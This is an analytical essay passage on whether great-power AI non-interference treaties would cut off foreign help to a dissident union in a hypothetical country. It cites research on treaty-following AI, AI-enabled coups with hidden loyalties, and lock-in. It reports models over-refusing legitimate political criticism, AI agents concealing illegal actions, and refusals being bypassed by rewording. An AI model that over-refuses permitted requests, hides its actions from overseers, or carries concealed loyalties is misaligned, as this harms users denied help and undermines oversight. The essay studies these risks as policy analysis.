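Under a loose tacit bargain, the rival's diplomats stay away from the trial and the news service's grant runs out. Nobody orders the rival's newspapers, churches, universities or AI companies to stop helping, so the union loses its most powerful ally, the rival government, but keeps many weaker ones. The president notices the diplomats' absence, and if it makes a foreign response seem unlikely enough, repression becomes the less risky choice.

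A strictly enforced bargain would require each power to control its AI as well as its diplomats. The rival government's AI agents would refuse any task that supported opponents of a regime in the other sphere. If the promise also covered companies, their models would have to refuse too, and inspectors from the dominant power could test them with requests like the union's. A nurse who reached the rival's assistant and asked how to organise a petition would be refused, just as at home. The union would then need allies who were not bound by the promise and who used AI that neither power controlled.

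### How AI could close the gaps

Governments have always had to carry out their promises through people, who can leak secrets, disobey or act on their own. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose AI agents that obey the state that uses them except when an order would break a designated treaty. Each government could then show its rival that its agents would keep a promise even if officials later wanted to break it.

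Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that such a treaty might bar AI agents from attacking vital infrastructure, interfering severely with a government's sovereignty, or supporting coups against "democratically elected or simply incumbent" governments. The choice of description would matter a great deal in Sarenia, where the president is the incumbent but has never won a free election. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider only the agents that states use, and leave those of companies and private citizens for later work.

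Inspectors would also have to check that each side was keeping its promise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could locate AI chips, rule out secret large training runs and confirm that they were testing the right model. None of these checks would reveal whether the rival's AI was writing leaflets for Sarenian nurses. Inspectors would have to monitor every copy of a model in use to find that out, which Scher and Thiergart call difficult. They thought that with a few years of research, developers could probably make the AI of 2024 refuse to violate international agreements, but that this might be extremely difficult with more capable systems.

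A model could also refuse more than the treaty required. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. In a separate test, three of the four models correctly labelled 95 per cent of such criticism as not mobilising people, so they could distinguish criticism from mobilisation but did not act on the difference. Companies have a reason to make models this cautious if regulators punish forbidden answers but not unnecessary refusals. A treaty on sovereignty could give the rival's companies the same incentive, and their models would then turn away Sarenians whom the treaty allowed them to help.

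Developers' existing rules offer some protection. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using its models for "eroding participation in civic processes", and OpenAI also says it will not let them enable persecution or mass surveillance. These rules would stop its models from helping the president hunt down union members, but would not oblige them to help the union. If OpenAI added a rule about respecting sovereignty, a model asked about petitions would have to judge whether the user was a citizen taking part in politics or a foreigner interfering in it, usually with no way to check.

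### A ruler who needs fewer people

Even dictators have had to keep enough people on their side. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to look after people or give them a say. They compare such governments with "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. AI could also help the police predict protests and stop them before they put pressure on the government.

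*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a faster route. A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to one person, and strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing. Peaceful movements have relied heavily on defections by the security forces, and an automated police force might have nobody who could defect. Replacing people in this way would require AI systems far more capable than those of 2025.

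Automation would also change how much an outside ally could achieve. Suppose it cuts the domestic cost of repression in the threshold example from 4 to 2.5, while conceding still costs the ruler 5 and a foreign response still adds 3. The ruler now concedes only if the chance of a response, *p*, is above 83 per cent, rather than one in three:

2.5 + 3*p* > 5
*p* > 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83

If the domestic cost falls below 2, even a guaranteed foreign response no longer deters the ruler. People with less power of their own would therefore need more reliable and more capable allies. A promise of non-interference could remove the last restraint on a ruler, but it would make little difference if foreigners could no longer deter that ruler.

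Sarenia's president would still depend on the dominant power, which owns the police systems. It could switch them off or build in the kind of hidden loyalty that Davidson and colleagues warn about. A reformer who came to office in Sarenia, as Alexander Dubček did in Prague in 1968, might discover that the police answered to a foreign government, which would not need to send tanks to stop the reforms.

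A promise that lasted too long could contribute to lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought paper by Lukas Finnveden and colleagues, argues that AI able to do any human task would make it possible to run an institution with fixed goals for millions of years. Most of the world's economic and military powers would have to set it up and let it defend itself. The paper lists foreign intervention, the deaths of leaders and internal rebellion among the things that have brought down governments. Automation could prevent a rebellion, and AI systems need not age. Mutual non-interference would remove much of the danger from abroad.

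Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such stability is possible. Two rival blocs would also be less stable than the single dominant institution they have in mind, since either bloc might outgrow the other. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that members of the Soviet party lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. The rival could have the same effect on Sarenia without supporting anyone there, as long as Sarenians could see how the rival's people lived.

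### Why help might still get through

Cheap and secret help would tempt both powers to cheat. Suppose that in the repeated game between two rivals, one power supports the other's dissidents in secret, gaining 2 a round, and that its rival has a chance *d* of discovering this in each round. After that, both support each other's dissidents permanently and get −3 a round. With *w* again standing for the weight on the next round, the total value of cheating, *V*, is:

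*V* = 2 + *w*[(1 − *d*)*V* − 3*d*/(1 − *w*)]

Collecting the terms in *V* gives:

*V*[1 − *w*(1 − *d*)] = 2 − 3*wd*/(1 − *w*)

Keeping the deal is worth 0, and the expression in square brackets is positive. Cheating therefore does not pay if the right-hand side is 0 or less:

*d* ≥ 2(1 − *w*)/(3*w*)

Strict enforcement can work without perfect surveillance if both governments care enough about the future. A patient power, with *w* at 0.9, will keep the deal if the chance of discovery is at least 7.4 per cent a round, while a less patient one, with *w* at 0.6, will keep it only if that chance is at least 44 per cent.

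AI could make secret foreign help either harder or easier to discover. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that AI agents without legal constraints would be less likely than human officials to refuse an illegal order or leak it to the press, and might be better at concealing what they had done. But the dominant power runs Sarenia's networks, so it would be well placed to notice foreign help arriving. It might still struggle to prove who sent the help, or blame the rival for something a student in a third country did.

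Secret help would be a poor substitute for open help. A diplomat cannot attend a trial in secret, and a ruler will not fear a response without some reason to expect one. If the police found hidden payments from the rival, the president would also have better evidence for calling the union a foreign front.

Countries outside the bargain could act more openly. An essay in Forethought's newsletter discusses how middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea could avoid falling under American control if the United States built AI far more capable than people. It suggests that they negotiate for access to the best AI by hosting data centres, investing in AI companies and being ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. A middle power with that much leverage could shelter Sarenian exiles or pay for their news service, but one that depended on the rival for its AI might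 stop helping them if the rival asked.

As a fallback, the essay proposes that middle powers demand superintelligence that refuses to violate their sovereignty. The promise would hold only if the Americans could not retrain, replace or switch off the superintelligence, so checking it would be like predicting "who would win this civil war". Even if the proposal worked, it would protect the middle powers as states but would not ensure that they helped dissidents elsewhere.

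AI companies are less independent as allies than they may seem. One of the principles of OpenAI's programme for other countries is to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI", so the company presents its work abroad as part of an American effort. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that the United States has set up a de facto licensing regime for its AI models. A company that needs its government's approval for its models will find it hard to keep helping people whom that government has agreed to ignore.

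Downloadable models are harder to control because nobody can recall every copy. Exiles could run one themselves and use it for translation, editing and advice. But Liu and colleagues note that every copy of a model keeps the restrictions trained into it, and Axios quotes the former official Saif Khan as expecting much of the world to lean towards Chinese downloadable models. A Sarenian exile might therefore download the same refusals that the union was trying to escape. Those refusals would not necessarily be hard to get around. In preliminary tests, Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the most resistant to reworded requests.

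A wider agreement on AI could restrict outsiders too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the most dangerous AI development, perhaps for decades. The coalition would attract other countries with benefits and, where necessary, pressure them with sanctions. It would also ban clusters of more than sixteen top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

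Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want to prevent human extinction and have no interest in silencing dissidents. Their plan would keep existing AI available, and sixteen AI chips can run a large downloadable model, so a group of exiles could still have a capable assistant. But inspectors would monitor every facility with more chips than that, and two governments would lead the body in charge. Those governments could use the plan's sanctions against a country that sheltered exiles they wanted to silence. The paper acknowledges that the plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but says the world faces a greater risk without it.

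The promise might also protect Sarenians by preventing a war. Data centres in Sarenia that served the dominant power would be obvious targets, and people there would have as little say in the war as in the bargain. Many union members might accept silence about the union if it were the only way to avoid war. But the two powers could remove much of the danger by promising not to attack each other. Patell and Guest define restraint as not threatening a rival's existence, and a petition for a free election in a neighbouring country poses no such threat, whatever its rulers may say.

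### Five terms that could keep help possible

The two powers could write a promise that made war less likely and still left the union some allies. The dominant power's leaders and Sarenia's president would prefer a promise without exceptions. But a regime that fears foreign support has to offer something in return for the promise, and it should have to offer less for a narrower one.

#### A ban limited to force and sabotage

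Under this term, the rival could not arm Sarenians, plan a coup or attack the power grid, but it could criticise the president, fund a newspaper and train the union. A vulnerable ruler might sign because the banned acts are most likely to end a regime suddenly.

Each power could build the ban into its own AI agents and watch its networks for attacks by the other's agents. An attack on a power station would be much easier to define than "interference". Influence campaigns would be the hardest cases, since AI could write a different message for each of eight million Sarenians and send them all under false names. The powers could ban messages that conceal which government sent them and allow those that a government openly signs. The president would dislike the signed messages too but could answer them, and readers could consider the source when deciding whether to believe them.

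#### A rights clause with review meetings

Sarenia's president might sign such a clause expecting to ignore it, as Soviet leaders did at Helsinki, especially if the dominant power wanted the rival's recognition or trade. No court would enforce the clause. Other governments could mention the union's leader by name at regular meetings, and citizens could quote the text, but those who quoted it might go to prison before it had any effect.

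The reviewers could also test each power's AI assistant by repeating the experiment that Liu and colleagues ran, asking it to help with a petition in Sarenia and with the same petition elsewhere. Anyone with access to the models could do this cheaply and publish the results. The reviewers would have to count evasive answers as well as refusals, or a government could pass the test by making its models vague. The clause could also require every supplier to tell users when it has left something out for legal reasons, and why, as OpenAI promises to do for its own consumer products.

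#### A right to leave

East Germany closed its border partly because it was losing workers it needed. A president who relied on machines would lose less when a nurse emigrated, and might be glad to see union organisers go. The same automation that weakened people at home could therefore make their ruler more willing to open the border. But exiles can embarrass a regime, and officials might let critics leave but keep their children in the country or cancel their pensions.

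The rival could not open Sarenia's border, but it could refuse trade or technology until the president did. A similar threat over trade worked on Romania in 1983. The results would be fairly easy to check, because the countries that took people in could count them and ask what they had paid to leave. The right to leave would mean nothing unless those countries kept their own borders open. Even then, it would not help the union's leader, who is in prison.

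#### Freedom for third parties

The rival's promise would bind only its own government, and the rival would agree not to punish companies, charities or other countries for helping Sarenians. The president would resist this exception most, because it would leave the union with many allies. The dominant power might still accept it to avoid false alarms, since if the rival had promised to control everyone, each leaflet by an exile would look like a breach of the treaty.

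Third parties could largely enforce this term themselves by continuing to help. They would need assurance that the rival would not cut off their AI in return for a favour from the dominant power, so middle powers would have to write guarantees of access into their own contracts. The rival could also cheat by passing money through charities. Requiring recipients to publish any government funding would discourage this but endanger some of them, so the union might have to give the names to an independent auditor instead.

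#### An expiry date

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests expiry dates as one way to make early deals between great powers more modest. Its basic case for such deals is that both parties gain and "nobody else is hurt". A promise that took away Sarenians' allies would hurt Sarenians, so there is more reason to make it temporary.

A ruler who wanted permanent security might still accept ten years, particularly if the danger seemed likely to pass. Patell and Guest note that a rival may need reassurance only until the strategic situation changes, for instance because the rival has caught up in AI. The term would need little enforcement, since either side could end the promise by declining to renew it. But as the end of the term approached, each power might start preparing for the other to interfere again. By then the dominant power might also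 be so far ahead that the rival no longer dared to help, and the union's leader could have spent ten years in prison.

Engineers would have to build the treaty's expiry date into the AI too. Otherwise the rival's models, and any successors built with the same restriction, might keep turning away Sarenian nurses after both governments had let the promise lapse.
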